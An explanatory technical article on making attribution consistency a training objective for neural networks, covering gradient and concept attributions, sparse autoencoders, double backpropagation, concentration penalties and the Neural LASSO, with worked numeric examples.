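# Attribution consistency as a training objective in neural networks

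## Gradients, concepts and what a faithful explanation is

A neural network has attribution consistency if its outputs rest on the same few features or concepts, whichever method is used to measure their contributions, and whether or not the input has undergone a harmless change such as a flip or a small crop. An attribution is a set of scores that divides one output among the parts of the input, or among concepts inside the network. In a gradient attribution, the scores come from derivatives. Researchers usually compute it post hoc, on a finished model that was trained without regard to the scores. Making attribution consistency a training objective means using the scores in training, through an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or through an architecture that constrains them.

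Attribution consistency is a training goal rather than a specific algorithm, and researchers pursue it through several methods. Attribution priors penalise attributions with unwanted properties. Explanation-guided learning trains a model to rely on evidence that people have marked as relevant. Self-explaining networks output concepts and their weights, and concept bottleneck models compute their answers only from named concepts.

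### Output scores and their gradients

A classifier computes a number, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A language model does the same for the tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit of a token y as h · W_y, the inner product of the network's hidden state h with a weight vector for that token. Many attribution methods work on the logit rather than the probability because an answer's probability can also rise when the logit of a rival answer falls.

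The gradient of a logit consists of its derivatives with respect to each input feature, such as a pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the derivative is the feature's coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. Gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's value by its derivative, is therefore a reasonable first attribution.

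Gradient times input fails where the function is flat. An example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

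IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Developers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

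Integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline, which for images is usually a black picture. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zero, features near zero get almost no attribution, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero. A black wing would therefore score almost nothing, even if the network depended on it heavily. The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), restating the theory, notes that other paths also preserve completeness, though they may give unequal scores to two variables that play identical roles.

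Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks, takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of feature maps: grids that record how strongly some pattern is present at each position. For each map Aₖ the method averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions to get a weight αₖ. It then forms the weighted sum of the maps and discards negative values:

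Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that raise the class score. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is 14 by 14 cells.

### Three things that "concept" can mean

A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. A bright patch on a bird's wing might reflect the wing's colour, pattern or shape. Concepts are meant to identify which of these the network uses. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that takes part in the network's computation, paired with a human-understandable description of what the variable represents. The description can fail to match the variable, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with concept explanations.

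In the simplest case, a concept is a labelled variable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an image network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match human annotations. Their bird classifier predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer turns those into scores for 200 species. A user who sees that the model has predicted the wrong beak shape can correct that value and see how the species prediction changes.

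A concept can also be a direction that a researcher finds in a trained network. The hidden layer's activations for one input form a vector. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors for pictures of a concept, for example stripes, from those for random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). The derivative of the zebra logit along that direction measures how sensitive the logit is to stripes at a given input. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose effect is stable.

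Both approaches need a person to supply the concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. SAEs are motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) train a small second network to rebuild an activation vector x from a learned dictionary of directions, x̂ = Σⱼ cⱼ fⱼ. Its loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. One feature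 in their study responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit for a following "s", as in "let's".

Dictionary features are less stable than such examples suggest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random seed. A feature that appears in one run but not the next may still be labeled accurately, but it is hard to regard it as *the* unit in which the network computes.

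### From inputs to concepts by the chain rule

When a logit ℓ depends on the input only through concept activations c₁, c₂ and so on, the chain rule of calculus splits the input gradient in two:

∂ℓ/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂cⱼ) × (∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The factor ∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ describes how a pixel affects a concept, and ∂ℓ/∂cⱼ describes how the concept affects the output. Concept attribution uses only the second factor and multiplies it by the concept's activation, cⱼ. The product, cⱼ × ∂ℓ/∂cⱼ, is called the concept contribution and is equivalent to gradient times input with the concept as the input.

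Consider a bird classifier with four concepts and a linear last layer with no constant term. For one photograph and one species it computes these values:

| Concept | Activation | Gradient of the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Curved beak | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Striped tail | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| White throat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The contributions sum to the logit, 3.2. Because the last layer is linear, each contribution equals the drop in the logit when its concept is set to zero. Setting "red wing" to zero, for example, lowers the logit by 2.0, to 1.2. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises "red wing" at a rate of 0.3 and "curved beak" at a rate of 0.1. The logit's derivative for that pixel is 2.0 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.7. A pixel map would show only the 0.7, which combines the effects of both concepts.

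The same arithmetic works for directions and dictionary features. If an activation vector contains cⱼ units of a direction fⱼ, the derivative of the logit with respect to cⱼ is the gradient at that layer projected onto fⱼ. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses these gradients to estimate how an output would change if one SAE feature were set to zero. The layers above an SAE are not linear, so the estimate is only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats features with large scores as a shortlist to check by removing them.

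A concept may also lie off the path, as when a separate model predicts it from the same hidden layer. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) handles this case by inverting the step from layer to concept. For a single concept g and an output f, the derivative becomes (∇g · ∇f)/‖∇g‖². The CAV score divides by ‖∇g‖ without the square, so it depends on how the layer scales its units. In a small network with output y = 0.1c₀ + c₁, Bai and colleagues show that the CAV score at a badly scaled layer is 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which reverses their order. In trained networks, the choice of normalisation made little difference, and the assumption that a concept is a straight direction mattered more.

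### Concentration, consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution can be concentrated, consistent, plausible or faithful, and none of these properties implies another. It is concentrated when most of the total falls on a few concepts, as in the bird example, where "red wing" has 62.5%. Consistency covers both agreement between attribution methods on the same model and input, and stability when the input undergoes a harmless change. An attribution is plausible if it looks right to people or overlaps with regions they have marked. It is faithful if its scores correctly predict what happens to the output when someone changes the parts they refer to.

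A concentrated attribution can be unfaithful. Suppose a method reported (3.2, 0, 0, 0) for the bird. These scores are as concentrated as possible and still sum to the logit, but they imply that erasing "curved beak" would change nothing, when it lowers the logit by 0.8. A perfectly faithful attribution can also be spread evenly, as it would be for a linear classifier in which 32 concepts contributed 0.1 each. If a network spreads its evidence that thinly, a short explanation of it will be wrong.

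The attributions for the flat function from earlier are consistent but not faithful. The gradient and gradient times input are both zero at x = 1.9, 2 and 2.1, which would mean that x contributes nothing. But setting x to zero reduces the output to zero.

Disagreement between attribution methods also does not prove that one is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the entire output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each variable ½. They call the preference for one answer somewhat subjective. Testing for faithfulness does not easily settle the choice. Zeroing either variable alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, and neither method's scores predict this drop for both variables. Both methods do predict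 the effect of zeroing the two together. An attribution is faithful with respect to a stated set of changes, and two methods can differ because they account for different changes.

Plausibility is the property most easily mistaken for faithfulness. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. One version computes each concept score from a small image patch, so the score's source can be traced. In that version, scores named for the body, wing or tail relied on the head as a proxy. The training labels help explain this, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, whether or not the wing was visible. A head that identifies the species is therefore enough to predict the wing attributes.

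In a model of that kind, the contribution assigned to the variable "red wing" can be exactly correct for the variable but misleading about the wing itself. Setting the variable to zero lowers the logit by the predicted 2.0, but painting over the wing in the photograph might change it very little. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the variable's effect, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its label. In their example, the contribution of a variable labelled "sports" is calculated correctly, but the label is incomplete because the variable also encodes gender.

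*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early language model, with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of features could still score well on the random copy, even though the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with key parts frozen near their random starting values came within 6% of fully trained SAEs on reconstruction.

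A faithful attribution can also look wrong. A common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights pixels on the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, the attribution is right to include those pixels, but they lower its score on the box test. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, make a similar distinction after surveying 138 studies: neither a description that predicts when a feature is active nor the feature's usefulness for steering a model shows that the model itself computes with that feature.

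### Why ordinary training supplies none of them

The usual classification loss depends only on the logits. A second network that reached 3.2 for the same bird through four contributions of 0.8 would have the same loss as the first if its other logits also matched, so the loss does not favor either network. The loss also leaves the gradients largely free, because it constrains the output at the training examples but not the slope around them. A network that was never trained on inputs with a part missing has no learned response to a black image or an erased word, so its output on such inputs is extrapolation.

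Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are meant to recover structure that training never created. They build a language model of the kind they recommend, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the bird data offer some independent support. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the 112 attributes out of an ordinary network and got an average error of 9.3%, against 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained to represent them. Even with the higher error, ordinary networks do contain usable concepts, and the apostrophe feature came from a model that nobody had trained to have one. But nothing guarantees that the attribution for a given model and output is short, stable or true.

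Guaranteeing one property would not ensure the others. A loss term that rewarded concentration would favour the first bird network over the one with four equal contributions, but it would not move the evidence for "red wing" from the bird's head to its wing.

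## How an attribution penalty enters the training loss

An attribution penalty is a term in the training loss that depends on the model's own attributions. For a model f with weights θ and a training set X, training then looks for the weights that minimise

(1/|X|) Σ [ L(f(x), y) + λ Ω(A(f, x)) ]

For an example x, the training loss is L + λΩ(A(x)), where L is the ordinary task loss, usually cross-entropy, and A is the attribution method. Ω turns the attribution scores into a single number, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) write the objective this way in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, interpret it probabilistically, hence the name "attribution prior". Minimising the sum amounts to finding the most probable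 weights when the prior probability of a set of attributions is proportional to e^(−λΩ).

The same objective covers explanation-guided learning. In the formulation in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), Ω compares the attribution with evidence that a person has marked. A concentration penalty needs no marked evidence because it only measures how widely the scores are spread.

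### One training step

Ordinary training has a forward pass, which computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. An attribution penalty puts another gradient computation between them. For concept contributions, a step looks like this:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    c      = encoder(x)                     # concept activations
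    logits = head(c)                        # end of the forward pass
    task   = cross_entropy(logits, y)

    s = sum of logits[y] over the batch
    g = gradient(s, c, keep_graph=True)     # first backward pass
    a = c * g                               # concept contributions
    penalty = mean of Omega(a) over the batch

    total = task + lambda * penalty
    theta = theta - rate * gradient(total, theta)   # second backward pass
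```

For input attributions, x replaces c. Summing the logits over the batch still gives each example its own gradient, as long as no example's logit depends on another example's concepts.

The option `keep_graph` is essential because software normally discards the record of how it computed a gradient. Without that record, g would count as a constant in the second backward pass. A penalty on g alone would then have no effect on the weights, and a penalty on c × g would affect them only by shrinking the activations.

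This procedure is called double backpropagation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, traces it to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun. He treats the forward pass and the first backward pass together as the forward pass of one network twice as deep. The second backward pass runs through the layers that computed the gradient and then through the original layers. Each weight matrix appears in both halves, so its update has two parts, one for its effect on the gradient calculation and one for its effect on the activations.

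The update depends on the mixed derivatives ∂²s/∂θ∂x, which describe how each input gradient changes with each weight. Their full table would have one entry for every pair of a weight and an input feature. The program never builds this table, because the update requires only its product with one vector, the derivative of Ω with respect to g.

### ReLU networks and smooth activations

To update the weights, the second backward pass computes the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights. This derivative is generally not zero in a ReLU network, even though the network is piecewise linear and the second derivative of a logit with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere.

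For a single unit s(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b) with v = 2 and w = 3, ds/dx = vw = 6 wherever wx + b is positive. Moving x a little does not change this derivative, but changing w or v does. If the penalty is |ds/dx|, its derivative is 2 with respect to w and 3 with respect to v. One gradient descent step on the penalty alone, at a learning rate of 0.1, reduces w to 2.8 and v to 1.7, which lowers ds/dx from 6 to 4.76.

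Etmann shows that the same holds for whole networks. ReLUs divide the input space into regions, and within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Within a region, a penalty on a logit's gradient therefore depends on the weights but not on the input. The biases, such as b in the example, affect the penalty only by changing where the regions begin and end.

The gradient jumps at a boundary between regions. If wx + b changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, ds/dx jumps from 6 to 0, and no derivative computed beforehand reflects this. Etmann explains that averaging over a batch reduces the problem because different examples cross boundaries at different times, so the average penalty changes in many small jumps rather than a few large ones.

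The derivative of a smooth activation function changes gradually instead of jumping. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded ReLU whose derivative is the sigmoid function σ(z). In the example, where z = wx + b, ds/dx becomes vw · σ(z), and its derivative with respect to b is vw · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At z = 0, ds/dx is 3 and its derivative with respect to b is 1.5, so training can reduce ds/dx by lowering b, which switches the unit off for this input. A ReLU unit provides no such signal. Softplus helps only near the boundary, because at z = 10 the derivative with respect to b is about 0.0003.

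### Cost in time and memory

Etmann counts the linear operations (forward and transposed) in a network of L layers. A training step without a penalty takes 2L − 1 of them. Adding a penalty generally raises this to 5L − 2, but only to 4L − 1 if the penalty uses the gradient of the training loss, because the first backward pass then serves both the loss and the penalty. A logit penalty in a ReLU network also takes 4L − 1, because the part of the second backward pass that runs through the original layers vanishes. This saving does not apply to smooth activations. For 50 layers, the counts are 99, 248 and 199, so a step with a penalty takes about two to two and a half times as many operations as one without.

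A penalty on the gradients of all C class outputs repeats the extra work C times, although Etmann gives an algorithm for ReLU networks that saves about a third. With 200 bird species, this still takes a lot of computation, which is a practical reason to differentiate only one output. Memory use grows because the software must store the intermediate values of both halves of the doubled network until the last pass, but it doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

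The attribution method can matter far more than these factors. Integrated Gradients needs many gradients for each example, and Hesse and colleagues cite a report by Liu and Avci of a thirty-fold increase in training time. Erion and colleagues introduced Expected Gradients to avoid this. Their method averages Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

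where α is uniform between 0 and 1. In training they can draw just one x′ and one α for each example, which adds a single gradient call to the step. They rely on the errors averaging out over many steps.

That argument does not fully cover penalties that use absolute values. Two noisy estimates of +1 and −1 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 1, so noise alone can produce a penalty. Hesse and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the predictive performance of their exact one-gradient method. Training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on batches of two images took 1.12 seconds per step and 14.57 GB of GPU memory with 32 baselines, compared with 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB with the one-gradient method. The one-gradient method was about 130 times faster, much more than the number of gradients would suggest, so the speedup may depend on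 this setup.

Their method removes the bias from every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients. Such a network cannot represent 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function on which gradient times input failed, because that function depends on constant terms. On ImageNet, removing the biases lowered ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy from 92.56% to 91.12%.

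A concept model with a linear last layer avoids the problem. The gradient of a logit with respect to a concept is the weight that connects them, so the forward pass provides everything needed to compute the contributions. A penalty on activation times gradient depends on the photograph, while a penalty on the gradient alone would be an ordinary weight penalty.

### Measures of concentration

Let aⱼ be the contribution of concept j to one output and n the number of concepts. Its share is pⱼ = |aⱼ| / Σₘ |aₘ|. The main candidates for Ω are:

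- L1 norm: Σⱼ |aⱼ|
- Entropy: H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, from 0 for a single concept to ln n for equal shares
- Gini coefficient: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n, from 0 for equal shares to 1 − 1/n for a single concept (training minimises −G)
- Mass outside the top k: one minus the sum of the k largest shares
- Effective number of concepts: 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ², from 1 for a single concept to n for equal shares

The bird classifier's contributions of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 can be compared with three alternatives:

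| Contributions | L1 | Entropy | Gini | Mass outside top 1 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.375 | 2.16 |
| 2.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.094 | 1.20 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.375 | 2.16 |

The L1 norm is the same for the first three rows, although their effective numbers range from 1.20 to 4. When all contributions are positive and add up to the logit, their L1 norm equals the logit, so an L1 penalty pushes the logit down regardless of how many concepts produce it. In the last row, every contribution is half its original size, so the L1 norm is also halved, but the evidence is no more concentrated.

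Erion and colleagues make a related point about L1 penalties on weights. A model with a weight of w/(2p) on each of p features gets a lower penalty than a model with a weight of w on one feature, because its weights add up to half as much.

A network can sometimes rescale its attributions without changing its predictions. If the encoder doubles every concept activation and the last layer halves its weights, the logits stay the same but an L1 penalty on the plain gradient halves. Activation times gradient is unaffected by this rescaling. Erion and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. A network could make this penalty arbitrarily small by scaling the attributions down, so they divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

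An L1 penalty can still be useful. It can remove a small contribution entirely, because the penalty's derivative does not shrink as the contribution approaches zero, and it discourages large positive and negative contributions that cancel. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017) obtained sparser input gradients with it in *The Neural LASSO*. However, a lower L1 norm alone does not show that the contributions have become more concentrated.

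Entropy depends only on each item's share of the total. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which describes concept bottlenecks for text, uses an L1 loss to limit the size of concept activations and an entropy loss to limit how many of them share the evidence. It applies both losses to activations rather than to contributions. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) applies entropy to attention weights, using the length of the text as the base of the logarithm so that the maximum is always 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same entropy formula only to measure how complex a finished explanation is.

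The Gini coefficient depends on the size of the vocabulary. If the bird model had 112 concepts and the other 108 contributed nothing, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.48 to 0.98 for the first row and from 0.70 to 0.99 for the second, leaving almost no difference between them. Entropy and the effective number would not change. The mass outside the top k has a different limitation, because someone has to choose k and the penalty does not depend on how the evidence is divided within the top k.

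Minimising the effective number also tends to increase the contribution of whichever concept already has the largest share. The derivative of Q = Σⱼ pⱼ² with respect to |aⱼ| is 2(pⱼ − Q)/S, where S = Σⱼ |aⱼ|, so a step that raises Q increases contributions whose share is above Q and reduces those whose share is below it. For the bird, Q is 0.46, so the step increases the contribution of "red wing", whose share is 0.625, and reduces the other three. The derivative does not depend on whether "red wing" is the right concept to use.

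The effective number used here differs from the similarly named quantity in the work of Ross and colleagues, which is the number of features whose gradient is at least a tenth of the largest. Applied to contributions, their definition gives 3 for the first row and 2 for the second. A count of this kind works for reporting but not as a penalty, because its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

### One output or the whole dataset

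A penalty can apply to the attributions of each output or to their average over the dataset. If a model classifies each of four photographs by a single concept, and the concept is different each time, every output has an effective number of 1 but the average attribution has an effective number of 4. A model can therefore be sparse for each output and still use its whole vocabulary.

Ross and colleagues penalise each example separately, and they built a synthetic dataset suited to this approach. It has 49 features and six regions, and the label in each region depends on a different pair of features. An ideal explanation for any one example would list very few features, but no short list would work for all of them.

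Erion and colleagues instead compute the Gini coefficient from each feature's mean absolute attribution over the dataset. They predicted ten-year survival from medical records, where a model that uses few variables overall could reduce the number of laboratory tests. This is feature selection, which has a different purpose from giving a short explanation of one prediction. If attributions over the whole dataset are concentrated on two concepts, those for a typical output must also be concentrated, but each output can rely on a few concepts even when those concepts differ from one output to the next.

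Dataset penalties are also sensitive to batch size, because training usually estimates the average from one batch. In the four-photograph example, the same model has an effective number of 1 with a batch of one and can have an effective number of 4 with a batch of four. Erion and colleagues avoided this in the survival experiment by using training sets of 100 patients, which fitted into a single batch.

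### Which output to differentiate, and what to do with signs

The logit of the correct class is the simplest choice, but a logit only matters relative to the other logits, and its gradient can change while the predictions stay the same. The log-probability takes the other classes into account:

∂ log p_y/∂cⱼ = ∂ℓ_y/∂cⱼ − Σₖ pₖ ∂ℓₖ/∂cⱼ

where pₖ is now the probability of class k and ℓₖ its logit. If "red wing" raised the logit of every species at a rate of 2.0, the two terms would cancel, correctly showing that it did not help to tell the species apart. However, the terms also cancel for every concept when the model is almost certain of its answer. The size of the gradient then approaches zero, and an L1 penalty has little effect on confident examples. Penalties on shares suffer less from this, until the total becomes too small to divide by reliably.

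For a single correct label, the cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability of that label, so the two gradients have the same size and opposite signs. Ross and colleagues differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities of *all* classes, which needs no label and gives a gradient that generally does not vanish for confident predictions. They report that this worked better than differentiating probabilities or log-odds. In preliminary experiments, their regularised networks also made less confident predictions, possibly because the penalty limits how fast confidence can change with the input.

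Dividing signed contributions by their total can give meaningless shares. Contributions of 3.0, −2.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.2, so their "shares" would be 15, −14.5 and 0.5. Using absolute values avoids this and preserves the size of the two large, opposing contributions. Absolute values are also needed when averaging over a dataset, because a concept that contributes +1 to half of the outputs and −1 to the other half has a signed average of zero even though the model uses it. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a penalty on its map has no effect on evidence against a class.

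Squaring the scores also removes their signs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a squared penalty to reduce a model's reliance on one unwanted concept direction, such as the background in bird photographs. Applied to a whole list of concepts, a squared penalty would discourage concentrating the contributions in a few of them. For example, four contributions of 0.8 and the pair 2.9 and 0.3 both total 3.2, but the sum of squares is 2.56 for the four and 8.5 for the pair.

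### Correlated concepts

Suppose the bird model also had a concept "red shoulder" that was active exactly when "red wing" was. The model could produce the same logits on every photograph with a contribution of 2.0 from one of them or 1.0 from each. The L1 norm would be 3.2 in both cases, but the effective number would be 2.16 if only one of the two contributed and 3.74 if both did equally. A concentration penalty would therefore move the model toward using only one, and which one could depend on a small difference early in training.

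Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Erion and colleagues had the opposite aim in predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. An ordinary network can end up relying on a single gene from each correlated group, which makes it hard to recognise the biological process involved. They therefore penalised the squared difference between the attributions of related genes:

Ω = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (āᵢ − āⱼ)²

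where āᵢ is a gene's mean absolute attribution and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known relationship between two genes. This spreads credit within a group. For a concept model, one could also add up the contributions of near-duplicates before computing the shares, so that the effective number counts groups and the division within a group makes no difference.

### Choosing lambda

The right size of λ depends on the units of the penalty. An L1 norm of contributions is in logits, while an entropy has a fixed maximum regardless of the logits. Even with the same Ω, different attribution methods need different values of λ. Hesse and colleagues searched five values from 0.01 to 100 separately for each method and settled on 0.1 for plain gradients and 1.0 for Expected Gradients. They kept the value found with one baseline when they used more baselines, so a new search might have improved the results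 for Expected Gradients.

A simple starting point is to weight the penalty so that it is initially about as large as the task loss. Erion and colleagues did this in the gene experiment, which gave a weight of 100. They added the penalty only after ordinary training, alternating between the two objectives for five more passes through the data. For the survival models, they tried 121 weights between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁵ and chose one based on validation performance.

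Validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing λ when the aim is to change *how* a model reaches its answers, since λ = 0 may well give the highest accuracy. For images, Erion and colleagues chose the λ with the lowest penalty among models whose test accuracy was within 10% of the baseline. This generous limit allowed accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to fall from 0.93 to 0.85. They also reported results for a 1% limit. Both sets of reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they used the test set to choose λ.

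Dembinsky and colleagues trained models on images with artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the class. They chose λ by accuracy on test images in which the shortcut was random. This accuracy measures the intended benefit more directly, but using it requires knowing the shortcut and having data without it.

Another approach is to choose the desired result and set λ to achieve it. Fel and colleagues present the penalty as a way to enforce a constraint, Ω ≤ ε, where ε is the largest violation tolerated, and note that a fixed λ need not satisfy it exactly. The training code could instead adjust λ during training. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) does this for the sparsity of activations, using a running average and keeping λ between a minimum and a maximum. A similar controller could raise λ whenever the average effective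 number of concepts exceeded three. Someone would still have to choose that limit, but it is easier to judge whether three concepts are enough for a bird than whether λ should be 0.1.

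## Penalties on the gradient at the input

The first attribution penalties applied to input features such as pixels, words and laboratory values. Every network has input features, so nobody had to define a set of concepts first. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation (1992) penalised the whole input gradient to improve generalisation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised it only at features that a person had marked as irrelevant.

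### Marking features as irrelevant

In a talk on this work, Ross and colleagues used the example of a network that learns to tell huskies from wolves. If the wolves in the training photographs mostly stand in snow, a snow detector has a low loss and is easy for training to find. Comparing the animals' faces would be a better solution, but it is harder to reach. A penalty on the gradient at background pixels makes the snow detector more costly. With Aᵢ = 1 for a feature marked irrelevant and 0 for any other, Erion and colleagues write the penalty as

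λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ)²

On several datasets, the penalised models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. Ross and colleagues also used the penalty without annotations to produce several classifiers with different decision boundaries for the same data.

A network can have a small gradient at the marked pixels and still rely on them. Suppose s is the share of a photograph that snow covers, and the wolf logit is 4σ(20(s − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function. With no snow or full snow, the derivative with respect to s is about 0.004, so the penalty is almost zero. But going from no snow to full snow raises the logit from about 0 to about 4. Erion and colleagues argue that penalties on gradients alone often change the decision boundary near the training examples without changing what the model relies on.

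Later methods kept the annotations but replaced the gradient. Liu and Avci (2019) penalised Integrated Gradients, which made training much slower. Rieger and colleagues (2020) used contextual decomposition, which computes one score for a whole group of features. Erion and colleagues note that this is efficient when a person has marked a few regions, but that separate scores for d features would take d extra forward passes per batch. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) constrained influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model. They argued that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary.

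### The Neural LASSO

Annotating every example takes a lot of work, and often nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant. The Neural LASSO, also from 2017, needs no annotations because it applies an L1 penalty to all input gradients. Ross and colleagues compared it with unpenalised training on six datasets. On the four without images, they also compared it with an L1 penalty on the network's weights. Each cell below gives test performance, followed by the average number of features whose gradient is at least a tenth of the largest. Performance is accuracy for the two image datasets and AUC for the others. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

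| Dataset | Inputs | No penalty | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 49 | 0.943 / 8 | 0.961 / 5 | 0.994 / 2 |
| Census income | 89 | 0.905 / 35 | 0.910 / 15 | 0.910 / 9 |
| Sepsis mortality | 47 | 0.708 / 35 | 0.816 / 27 | 0.827 / 20 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 0.900 / 4,167 | 0.862 / 269 | 0.820 / 35 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 99.3% / 408 | – | 99.1% / 166 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 80.9% / 1,472 | – | 79.3% / 1,432 |

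Each synthetic label depends on two features, and the gradient penalty recovered that number. On the sepsis data, the network without a penalty overfitted and did worse than logistic regression, which reached an AUC of 0.809. Most of the improvement came from regularisation in general, since the weight penalty achieved nearly the same AUC as the gradient penalty.

The newsgroup task was to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The penalty cut the number of words from 4,167 to 35, but AUC fell by 0.08. Ross and colleagues concluded that sparsity was not a useful assumption for this dataset. On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and hardly reduced the number of pixels.

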